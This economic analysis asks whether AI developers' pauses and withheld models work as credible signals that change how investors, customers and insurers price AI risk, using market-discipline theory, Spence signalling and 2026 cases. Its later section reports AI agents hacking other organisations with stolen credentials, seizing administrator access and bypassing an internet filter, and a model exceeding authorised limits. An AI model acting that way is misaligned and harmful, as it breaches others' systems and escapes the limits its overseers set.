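# Market discipline of AI developers: whether pauses and withheld models change how AI risk is priced

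## What market discipline means and how a costly signal is supposed to trigger it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

Market discipline is the pressure that investors, customers and insurers put on a firm to limit its risks, by raising its costs or withdrawing when they think the risks have grown. The idea comes mainly from banking, where depositors and bondholders can lose money if a bank takes bad risks. Basel II, the international accord on bank regulation, made market discipline one of its three pillars, alongside capital requirements and official supervision. But Eling (2010), in *What do we know about market discipline in insurance?*, found no agreed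 definition among academics or practitioners, and none from the Basel Committee.

Some people hope that an AI developer can trigger this pressure by doing something visible and expensive, such as withholding a finished model or delaying a training run. Outsiders would then revise their view of how risky AI development is. In response they would reprice, meaning they would change the terms they offer, whether a share price, an interest rate, a contract or a premium.

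### Three channels

Repricing affects a developer most directly through its cost of capital. When its share price is lower, a company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 94 million new shares at $106.45 each, or about 109 million at the previous close of $91.88. Lenders can also charge more interest or lend less. Slides from a Chicago Fed conference on banking list the quantity of debt available to a firm, along with its stock and bond prices, among the things to watch.

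Customers can also put pressure on developers through sales and contracts. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model can switch to a rival, insist on an audit, or ask the developer to cover its losses if something goes wrong. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) noted in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI providers had already offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, so customers' doubts could already cost sellers money.

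Insurers can raise a premium or a deductible, exclude a kind of loss from the policy, or refuse cover. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in places prone to natural disasters, where owners facing rising premiums put on new roofs and accepted higher deductibles to get better rates.

The people who can exert discipline through these channels differ considerably between developers. Venture funds and large cloud companies financed much of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their other businesses. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. OpenAI remained private, so it has no daily share price that could show how its investors react. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to businesses and individual subscribers. Insurers are exposed to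 AI risk mostly through policies they already sell, and Tomei and colleagues name technology errors and omissions, cyber, professional, media and employment practices liability.

Regulation, courts and public pressure work differently from market discipline. A regulator can order a firm to hold more capital or keep a product off the market, and the official who gives the order loses no money if the firm fails. Courts award damages after the harm, often to people who never dealt with the firm. Public pressure can come from anyone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its market debut to call for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. As protesters, they do not set the terms on which Anthropic borrows, sells or buys insurance.

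Market discipline overlaps with litigation and regulation. An insurer that expects lawsuits will charge for them, and a law that compels disclosure gives investors information they can price. Basel II relied on this combination of required disclosure and market pricing.

### Monitoring and influence

Most of the banking literature splits market discipline into monitoring and influence. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, define monitoring as investors accurately understanding changes in a firm's condition and promptly building them into its security prices. Influence is the process by which a price change leads managers to counteract the problem, and it can be absent even when investors monitor very well.

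Bliss and Flannery looked for evidence that investors influenced managers at 107 American bank holding companies between 1986 and 1997. They tested whether managers acted differently after their company's stocks or bonds had done badly over the preceding three quarters, and whether those actions then raised the value of the securities. Their main tests gave very little evidence of such influence. In a cruder test that counted only the direction of effects, they found eight significant cases of helpful stockholder influence out of 36, and four of harmful influence. They concluded that supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to restrain banks.

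In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Raghuram Rajan pointed out a problem with any test of this kind. If discipline works well, managers foresee how investors will react and avoid the mistake, so the researcher sees no reaction. He also expected prices to fall most where investors had given up on managers fixing the problem, so the biggest signals would precede the least action. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) later provided more favourable evidence. It compared each bank with the best performers among similar banks and found that managers adjusted key strategic variables after a warning from the stock market, such as unusually high volatility. Investors can therefore influence managers through share prices, but a price move alone doesn't show that they have.

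Bliss and Flannery make two further points that apply to AI developers. First, a falling price suggests that investors want a change, while a rising price generally does not. On that view, Anthropic's gain on 30 November put no pressure on Anthropic. If it disciplined anyone, it did so by making managers at other firms want the same reward. Second, a firm's investors disagree about risk. Bondholders mainly want the firm to avoid default because they don't share in the gains from a large success, whereas stockholders may welcome a riskier strategy if the expected return compensates them for the risk. A developer that raises its money by selling shares is therefore accountable to the investors who are more willing to take risks.

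### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues observe that uncertainty about AI risk keeps large companies from adopting the technology. Buyers already treat AI risk as a business risk but lack the tools to measure or reduce it. The paper calls this a market failure because nobody is properly measuring the private costs of AI or pricing the harm it does to third parties. On this account, correcting the failure would improve both adoption and safety.

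They express an investor's position in a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment, E(X) its expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of that return (how widely the outcomes spread), and λ the investor's aversion to risk. An investment with an expected return of 20 and a standard deviation of 30 is worth 5 to an investor whose λ is 0.5, and 14 to one whose λ is 0.2. Tomei and colleagues think λ is low during periods of hype, and that this is why money then flows into riskier projects.

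Tomei and colleagues propose four mechanisms to improve on this. Insurance spreads risk and prices it. Auditing lets an independent party check a developer's claims without publishing its secrets. Procurement standards let large buyers, such as the American military, set conditions for their suppliers, and investors' due diligence steers capital towards firms that can answer hard questions. All four depend on information, so the paper's central recommendation is standardised disclosure about AI systems, in terms that people without technical expertise can compare. The mechanisms' appeal over regulation alone is that a firm that fails to satisfy its insurer or its largest customer suffers financially without anyone passing a law. They do not claim that market forces are enough to protect society, and they see a role for governments in setting standards and subsidising the mechanisms.

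This is a reasonable case for better information, but its examples give limited support to the idea that investors will act in advance. BP lost $105 billion of market value, or 55%, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing better disclosure and governance. But that pressure came after the spill, whereas a pause would have to change prices before anything had gone wrong. Another example is Zoom, the video-call company, but it too hired outside security auditors and strengthened its encryption only after its weaknesses had attracted scrutiny. The property owners with their new roofs are a better precedent, though insurers of buildings have long records of past claims and insurers of AI do not. Tomei and colleagues also concede that opaque systems and widely shared models make the risk hard to assess.

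The mathematics leaves another gap. Tomei and colleagues let risk aversion depend on information asymmetry I, meaning how much less outsiders know than the developer does:

λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)

The baseline λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion under full transparency, and s measures how ignorance (I) changes it. When I is 1, investors act about 1.6 times as risk-averse as they would under full transparency if s is 0.5, and about 0.6 times as risk-averse if s is −0.5. Disclosure would therefore make investors more lenient if s is positive and stricter if it is negative. The model does not establish which case describes AI, so anyone who hopes disclosure will restrain developers has to assume that investors are now less cautious than they would be with full information.

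Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies more on example than on disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and said that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the November delay, described this "Race to the Top" as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. His main evidence comes from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

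This testimony comes from an interested party, and it mostly concerns engineers choosing an employer, who are not pricing a loss they would bear. It is still a plausible account of how one firm's conduct can put pressure on another.

### The argument in five premises

The hope that a pause will change how outsiders price AI risk combines Amodei's idea that one developer's conduct can influence the others with Tomei and colleagues' idea that investors, customers and insurers can exert that influence. The costly signal connects the two ideas. It is an observable act that conveys hidden information because a firm without the claimed quality would lose more than it gained by doing it. The argument has five premises.

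1. **Outsiders can observe the act and check it.** Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date for the training run or would see the new one. Outside checks are possible in principle. Shortly before the announcement Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff about the speed of its progress.

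2. **A careless developer would not copy it.** If a firm with poor safeguards could announce the same delay at little cost, the announcement would tell investors nothing about which kind of firm they were dealing with. Amodei's position is that such choices are expensive: he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, and calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

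3. **The audience would itself bear some of the loss.** An insurer who must pay claims has a reason to care how a model behaves, and so does a customer whose systems the model could damage. A stranger who would suffer in a cyberattack has an even better reason but no contract with the developer to renegotiate. The expected return in the formula above likewise leaves out harm to third parties unless someone deliberately adds it.

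4. **The audience therefore changes its terms, for this developer or for its rivals.** The "therefore" is important. Shares can rise on the day of a pause for reasons that have nothing to do with risk, and a rise of that sort does not count.

5. **The change is large enough to alter what developers do.** This is influence, as distinct from monitoring. A slightly higher cost of capital will not slow a company that expects an enormous prize for finishing first.

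The argument works only if all five premises hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. They are probably not independent, since an act that outsiders can verify is also harder to fake, but the calculation is still a reason not to rely heavily on any one premise.

### Which way the repricing has to go

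After a pause, investors might conclude that the developer is more careful than they had thought. Or they might reason that if the people closest to the technology are worried, every developer is riskier than it looked. They could also believe both, or decide that the pausing firm will soon lose its customers.

Suppose investors demand a return of 10% a year from every developer before the pause. The figures below are invented to show how the incentives differ.

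| What investors conclude | Return demanded from the pausing firm | Return demanded from rivals | Incentive for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| This firm is safer than it looked | 9% | 10% | Rivals gain by becoming more careful |
| The whole industry is riskier than it looked | 12% | 12% | Everyone's capital costs more, and care earns no advantage |
| Both | 11% | 13% | Everyone's capital costs more, and care earns an advantage |
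| This firm will lose ground to its rivals | 11% | 9% | Care costs the firm money |

To reward caution, investors have to give the firm that paused better financing terms than they give its rivals. Whether those terms are better than the firm had before matters less. If financing costs rose equally across the industry, that might still slow AI development by making it more expensive, but the firm that caused the rise would pay more too, and a firm that foresaw this would have a reason to keep quiet.

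Even if investors believe a pause makes the firm safer, its effect on the firm's value depends on how averse they are to risk. In the risk-adjusted formula, the pause lowers the expected return because the firm loses sales, but it also lowers the standard deviation. Say the expected return falls from 20 to 18 and the standard deviation from 30 to 24. For a cautious investor with a λ of 0.5, the firm's value rises from 5 to 6. For a bolder one with a λ of 0.2, it falls from 14 to 13.2. A pause would therefore be least welcome during a boom, when investors tend to be less cautious.

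Experience in finance also suggests that investors judge the risks of individual institutions better than risks to the whole system. A speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2003) argued that "market discipline's limitations are in the large, not so much in the small". The speaker pointed to a shortage of information about system-wide risk and a gap between what is rational for each institution and what is desirable for all of them together. If AI resembles finance in this respect, investors will be better at telling a careful developer from a careless one than at pricing a danger that developers create together.

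## When holding back a model is a credible signal

The hiring model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) helps show when a careless developer would not copy a careful one's pause. Spence asked how an employer can learn anything from an applicant's education when every applicant wants to look productive.

### Spence's job market

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and may take a long time to find out after hiring. The employer can see other attributes. Applicants can't change some of these, such as their age, but they can acquire others, such as education, by spending time, effort and money. Spence calls the attributes they can acquire signals.

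In his example, a member of Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a member of Group II is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a member of Group I y and a member of Group II y/2. He assumes that education adds nothing to anyone's productivity. The employer believes that everyone with at least y\* units of education belongs to Group II, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

An applicant then has reason to get either no education or exactly y\*, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. Members of Group I will get none if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* is above 1. Members of Group II will get y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore confirms the employer's belief, since only the more productive group gets the education. If y\* is 1.5, for example, studying nets 0.5 for someone in Group I and 1.25 for someone in Group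 II, while not studying nets 1 for either.

A larger sacrifice is not necessarily more informative. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 would make Group II spend more on education without improving the sorting.

The same market can also settle into a state where the types pool, meaning that everyone gets the education and it reveals nothing about them. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone without the education belongs to Group I, and that people who have it are an average mix of both groups. If half of all applicants belong to Group I, everyone will get the education as long as y\* is below 0.5, because they would lose more in wages by going without it.

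Spence had in mind markets with many signallers, each appearing too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Neither assumption fits AI developers well, because there are only a few leading ones and they make announcements often. A reputation for honesty could therefore make their statements credible even when the cost of a pause does not, which strengthens the case for pauses as signals.

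Spence's model also assumes that employers see how workers perform and correct their mistaken beliefs about education. Investors in AI get much less feedback, because even a careless developer may go for years without a serious accident. Investors who misread a pause could therefore stay wrong for a long time.

### A delay of t weeks

Suppose that a developer gains V if investors believe it is careful, through a higher share price, cheaper debt or better contracts. Each week of delay costs a careful developer c1 and a careless one c2. The careful developer is willing to delay for t weeks if the total cost is no more than V, and the careless one is unwilling if the total cost is at least V. The delay separates them only if

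c1·t ≤ V ≤ c2·t

In an invented example, V is $10 billion, c1 is $1.5 billion a week and c2 is $2.5 billion a week. The careful developer will wait up to about 6.7 weeks (10 ÷ 1.5), and the careless one up to 4 weeks (10 ÷ 2.5). Only the careful developer would therefore accept a delay of between 4 and about 6.7 weeks.

| Delay | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who delays |
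|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $5.5bn | $2.5bn | Both |
| 6 weeks | $1bn | −$5bn | Only the careful one |
| 8 weeks | −$2bn | −$10bn | Neither |

Now suppose each week of delay costs both developers $2 billion. Both would come out $2 billion ahead by signaling with a four-week delay, and $2 billion behind with a six-week one. At exactly five weeks both break even, so the careless developer has no reason not to delay too. Investors therefore can't use a delay of any length to tell which developer is careful, even if a firm gives up $10 billion by delaying.

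This is why cost alone doesn't make a pause a credible signal. When Amodei points to the revenue that Anthropic has given up, he gives evidence about c1, the cost of a pause to Anthropic. The signal is credible only if c2, the cost to a less careful firm, is higher, and evidence for that is much harder to find.

The size of V also matters, and it depends on the repricing that the pause is supposed to cause. If investors would pay only $1 billion for care, the separating delays in the example shrink to between about three and five days. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on AI companies' claims to act for the public good, describes a version of this problem, in which even well-intentioned developers cannot afford better practices. A firm that still delayed for six weeks would need a reason other than the reward from investors, which might be real concern about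 safety or one of the commercial motives discussed below.

V may also be larger for the careless developer. Say a reputation for care is worth $20 billion to it, because the reputation would keep customers and regulators from looking closely. It would then accept almost eight weeks of delay, longer than the careful developer would, so no length of delay would distinguish the two. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise this problem for governments that want to reassure rivals about their use of powerful AI. If the eventual prize is big enough, an aggressive government will make the sacrifices needed to look restrained while it waits for its chance. Developers who expect an enormous prize for finishing first would have a similar incentive.

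Signals may also be available only in certain sizes, a practical difficulty Spence noticed with education. If a developer's product schedule allowed only a three-week delay or a thirteen-week one, neither would fall in the range that separates careful developers from careless ones, even though each week costs the careless developer more.

### Why the costs might differ, and why they might not

The best reason to expect a delay to cost a careful developer less than a careless one is that the careful developer uses the time to make its model safer. Suppose both lose $2.5 billion of sales a week. If each week of testing and fixing the model lowers the careful developer's expected losses from accidents by $1 billion, its net cost is $1.5 billion a week. The careless developer leaves the model as it was, or doesn't count accident losses as its own, so its net cost is the full $2.5 billion.

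This argument depends on what "careless" means. A developer with poor safeguards probably has more faults left to find, so a week of testing might save it more money than it would save a rival that had tested all along. If it used the delay to test, the delay would then cost it less overall than the rival, and holding back the model would not be a credible signal of care. The argument holds for firms that don't care about accidents, but is weaker for firms that have neglected safety and are willing to catch up.

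The cost of waiting also depends on a firm's competitive position. A developer that is well ahead loses few customers by waiting a week, because they have nowhere better to go, and a rich one can absorb the loss more easily. Suppose a careless leader loses $1 billion a week and a careful follower loses $3 billion. With V still at $10 billion, the leader can afford to wait ten weeks and the follower a little over three. Only the careless firm could afford a six-week delay, so investors would reward the wrong one.

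Anthropic's policy ties pausing to whether it is ahead of its competitors. Axios reported that the company previously paused development of potentially dangerous models but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming website, Anthropic promises in the revised policy to "delay" development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under such a rule, a pause implies that Anthropic believes it is ahead, which shareholders would welcome even if they gave no thought to safety.

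The revision also shows that a developer's type can change after it has sent a signal. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models assume a fixed type, whereas governments change their staff and the staff change their minds. The same happens in companies. An investor who buys shares because of a pause this year is betting on how the firm will behave for years, perhaps under other managers and certainly under different competitive pressure.

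### A pause is also news about the model

So far, the only thing hidden from outsiders has been how careful the developer is. But developers also know more than outsiders about their models, and a cautious developer is most likely to pause when it has found something alarming. Investors therefore learn from a pause about both the developer's caution and the model's risks.

In another invented case, half of developers are careful, half are careless, and 20% of each group's models are dangerous. Careful developers pause for 90% of dangerous models and, because their tests sometimes raise false alarms, for 10% of safe ones. Careless developers pause for 30% of dangerous models and never for safe ones. For 1,000 developers with one model each, the numbers are as follows.

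| Developer and model | Number | Number that pause |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, dangerous model | 100 | 90 |
| Careful, safe model | 400 | 40 |
| Careless, dangerous model | 100 | 30 |
| Careless, safe model | 400 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that investors should assign to each hidden fact after a pause. It divides the number of pauses in which the fact is true by the number of all pauses:

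P(careful | pause) = (90 + 40) ÷ 160 = 81%

P(dangerous | pause) = (90 + 30) ÷ 160 = 75%

The pause raises investors' belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 81%, which should raise its share price. It also raises their belief that the model is dangerous from 20% to 75%, which should lower the price. The overall effect depends on how much investors value each. If a firm known to be careful is worth $100 billion more than one known to be careless, and a model known to be dangerous reduces the firm's value by $40 billion, the pause raises that value by about $9 billion. If the dangerous model reduces it by $80 billion instead, the pause lowers the firm's value by about $13 billion. A product recall can similarly suggest to customers that the company is careful and that the product is dangerous.

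Investors also learn when a developer doesn't pause. Among the 840 developers who go ahead, 44% are careful and about 10% have a dangerous model. Investors should trust these firms slightly less than before and worry only half as much about their models. If a dangerous model costs $80 billion, a firm gains about $2 billion by not pausing. A developer that cared only about its share price would have a strong reason to release the model.

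The incentive changes if outsiders already know that the model is dangerous, because a pause then reveals no further bad news about it. Investors who know about the danger should put the chance that the developer is careful at 75% if it pauses (90 out of 120) and at 12.5% if it doesn't (10 out of 80). Publishing evidence of danger along with the pause therefore makes the pause a clearer signal of care, provided outsiders can trust the evidence. Anthropic published such evidence in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The document was 244 pages long, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*.

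But evidence that a model is dangerous can also be good news for shareholders. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is probably very good at writing software, which customers pay for. The share price might rise after a pause because investors expect a better product, and that rise would not count as market discipline.

### Four kinds of cost

A signal's credibility also depends on when the developer bears its cost and whether it can avoid that cost. In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study of signals about AI from governments and companies, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described four kinds of cost. The scheme comes from international relations, where Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) derived it by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what happens next. The last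 column of the table below applies each kind to a pause.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | A possible equivalent for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A published promise to stop at a stated level of danger |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | Investment in testing facilities | Money already spent on a model that the firm then abandons |
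| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Sustained verification of AI systems | Sales lost in each week of delay |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models | Safety work that makes the finished product easier to sell |

CSET's general definition of a costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a penalty if it backs down. This fits tying hands but not lost sales, which a developer suffers by keeping its promise. More importantly for investors, the definition covers whether a signal is costly but not Spence's question of whether it would be more costly for a careless sender.

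A delay is mostly an installment cost, meaning one incurred over time. A developer that announces a six-week delay has lost almost nothing that day, and investors who buy its shares that afternoon are trusting it to complete the delay. Quek notes that the sender of a signal can stop incurring these costs, and may need to tie its hands to make them credible. A developer could do this by publishing the date on which it will resume, or by letting an outside body decide when it resumes.

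A developer can also abandon a commitment meant to tie its hands. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was such a commitment, and the company replaced it when competition made it expensive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the promise was in force when Anthropic was worth $183 billion and gone by the time it was worth $380 billion. A developer has reason to keep such a promise only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it, and a pause tends to mean giving up more as the business grows.

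Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the four kinds of signal. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, whereas reducible costs did so even when they were low. If investors react in the same way, a delay of a few days would add little credibility, and a developer on a small budget would do better to spend on safety work whose cost it could later recover.

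Even a costly signal may not persuade its audience. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, by Quek, reports earlier experiments in which people with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but the people receiving the signal did not back down as the senders expected. Those experiments were about conflict between adversaries, and investors may interpret signals better because they have money at stake and time to study a firm. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that investors will understand a sacrifice as the developer intended.

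### The first Claude

CSET's main example of a developer holding back a model is Anthropic's delay of the first Claude. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. CSET believed Anthropic did this to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to win back the lost revenue through a larger market share.

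Amodei has since given a similar account on a podcast. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, but did not release it for fear of setting off an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Anthropic discussed the timing in its March 2023 statement, *Core views on AI safety*. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader quoted the company's explanation that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap to the public state of the art was smaller. The reader took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead, but wasn't sure.

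The episode is reasonable evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up being first. It was a weaker signal to investors, partly because Anthropic gave this explanation after it had started deploying the model, so the public could not react to it during the delay. The sacrifice also looks larger in hindsight, because nobody knew before ChatGPT how many people would want to use a chatbot. What a delay reveals about a developer's character depends on the loss the developer expected when it decided to wait. CSET also did not show that a less careful company in Anthropic's position would have lost more by waiting.

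Anthropic's stated aim was to prevent a race, and it may not have been trying to impress anyone, but the delay could still be a signal. Spence's applicants can get an education without thinking about what it signals, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that not all signals are intentional. An unplanned signal may even be more trustworthy, since the sender had less reason to fake it.

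### Other reasons for a pause

A developer may have reasons to pause that are unrelated to caution, and any of these would reduce what a careless firm loses by pausing.

TPI Media Group reported that the postponement of Mythos met with scepticism as well as alarm, because awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business and would make a stock-market listing more attractive. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher who thinks Anthropic has neglected the everyday harms of AI, said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Tech Trenches, also critical of the company, concedes that a timeline cannot show intent.

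Publicity changes the calculation whatever the developer's motive, so investors don't need to settle the question of intent. Suppose the attention is worth $1 billion a week to either type of developer. In the first invented case, a week of delay then costs the careful developer $0.5 billion and the careless one $1.5 billion. Only delays between about 6.7 and 20 weeks now separate the two. A six-week delay, which only the careful developer would have chosen before, becomes worth copying for the careless one. If the attention were worth $2.5 billion a week, the careless developer would lose nothing by waiting, and no delay could separate them.

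A developer might hold back a model because it is short of computing power. If it lacks the chips to run the model for customers, it gives up few sales by withholding it. Delaying a training run can even earn money, because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, occupies many chips that could instead serve customers who are already paying. A developer short of chips would probably show other signs of scarcity, such as tighter usage limits on existing products. This explanation would be less plausible if the freed chips sat idle or went to safety testing.

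**An unready product.** In April 2025, Palazzolo reported in *AI Agenda* that problems with Meta's Llama 4 model had slightly delayed its release. A developer in that position could describe the delay as caution without giving up any sales, because it had nothing ready to sell. Outsiders would find this hard to rule out, since safety problems and ordinary defects can look alike and often need the same engineers to fix them.

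Buhai's *Real Option AI* (2025) offers a theory of why AI companies go quiet before big releases. In the model, a firm knows the state of its technology, but the public learns about it only from noisy results that the firm publishes from time to time. The firm can make a cheap, reversible improvement (a "patch") or an expensive change that is harder to undo (a "pivot"). It can also publish less or stop publishing. Buhai shows that if stopping costs little enough, the firm will announce short quiet periods around the points where it is about to act. New results then don't swing outsiders' beliefs just before the decision.

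His model predicts that companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, then a burst of them at release. A period of silence may therefore be part of the ordinary product cycle.

Buhai's model gives only limited support to the suspicion that a safety pause is really about timing. It is a theory with testable predictions, but it does not include safety pauses or establish any company's motive. Its quiet periods are short and announced in advance, and Buhai concludes that silence within them "is not itself a signal" because everyone can see that the firm has stopped publishing. A developer that stops for six weeks and cites danger is doing something different. Investors can still use the model to look for a pattern. If a company's supposed safety pauses regularly ended in a major launch, routine timing would become a more likely explanation.

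These motives make a pause weaker evidence both that the developer is careful and that its model is dangerous. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, if commercial reasons lead a fifth of both the careful and the careless developers who would otherwise have gone ahead to pause, the number of pauses rises from 160 to 328. Of these, 204 come from careful developers and 136 involve dangerous models. Investors who see a pause should then put the chance that the developer is careful at 62% instead of 81%, and the chance that the model is dangerous at 41% instead of 75%.

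## The models and training runs held back in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter analysis by thezvi, this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a leading developer had initially kept a new model from the public entirely. Over the next eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI also held back other models and interrupted or postponed training.

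### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's security staff had found that Mythos could discover and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if someone asked it to, as iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, reported. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same weaknesses. There were roughly 50 of these partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*

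Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to the company. Amodei dates the delay from February, when Anthropic first had models this capable. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic waited until it had stronger safeguards against hacking and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The four months from February to June probably overstate the sacrifice, because any developer spends some weeks testing a new model before selling it.

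Outsiders had unusually good evidence that the danger was real. Thezvi accepted Anthropic's account because the company had demonstrated many of the bugs and some of the world's largest technology and security firms had agreed to take part. A false claim would soon have backfired, and a careless firm with an ordinary model could not have faked this evidence.

A careless firm with an equally powerful model might also have restricted access for commercial reasons. Bloomberg pointed out that Mythos was expensive to run and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Restricting access also made it harder for rivals to distill the model, or train their own models on its answers. OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product at the time and also planned to offer it only to chosen partners. Either OpenAI shared Anthropic's worry, or a limited release had few enough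 drawbacks to be attractive for other reasons.

The restriction also partly failed, because an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, as Tech Trenches notes. Anyone judging Anthropic's caution should weigh that security lapse against its decision to withhold the model.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered work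 to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI began rolling out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted that hold. The hold may have delayed later models, but OpenAI still launched a major product that summer.

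Anthropic said on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In one case an early version of a model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another party's system, and changed settings there. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

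Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited these pauses to a public letter both companies had endorsed. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

His remark points to the main weakness of these pauses as signals. Even a careless developer would probably pause after its agents had attacked another company, if only to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. The length of the pause and the repairs made during it could still distinguish a careful firm, but outsiders can't see those as easily.

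OpenAI began another pause in September. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

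This pause was broader than the one in August and had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it would decide for itself when it was confident enough. The pause could become very expensive, but outsiders could not estimate the cost in advance.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to a Reuters summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

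This decision to withhold an upgrade probably cost OpenAI sales, because its customers had a strong alternative. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged it clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next versions arrived.

It is harder to say how much the decision reveals about OpenAI's caution, because a firm that cared only about profit might also have shelved the model. A model that oversteps its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a worse product, because business customers would not want it deleting files or logging in to systems without permission. The decision is still better evidence of caution than the August pause, since OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had used the model.

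### Anthropic's delay from November to January

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for a new model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay was to last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

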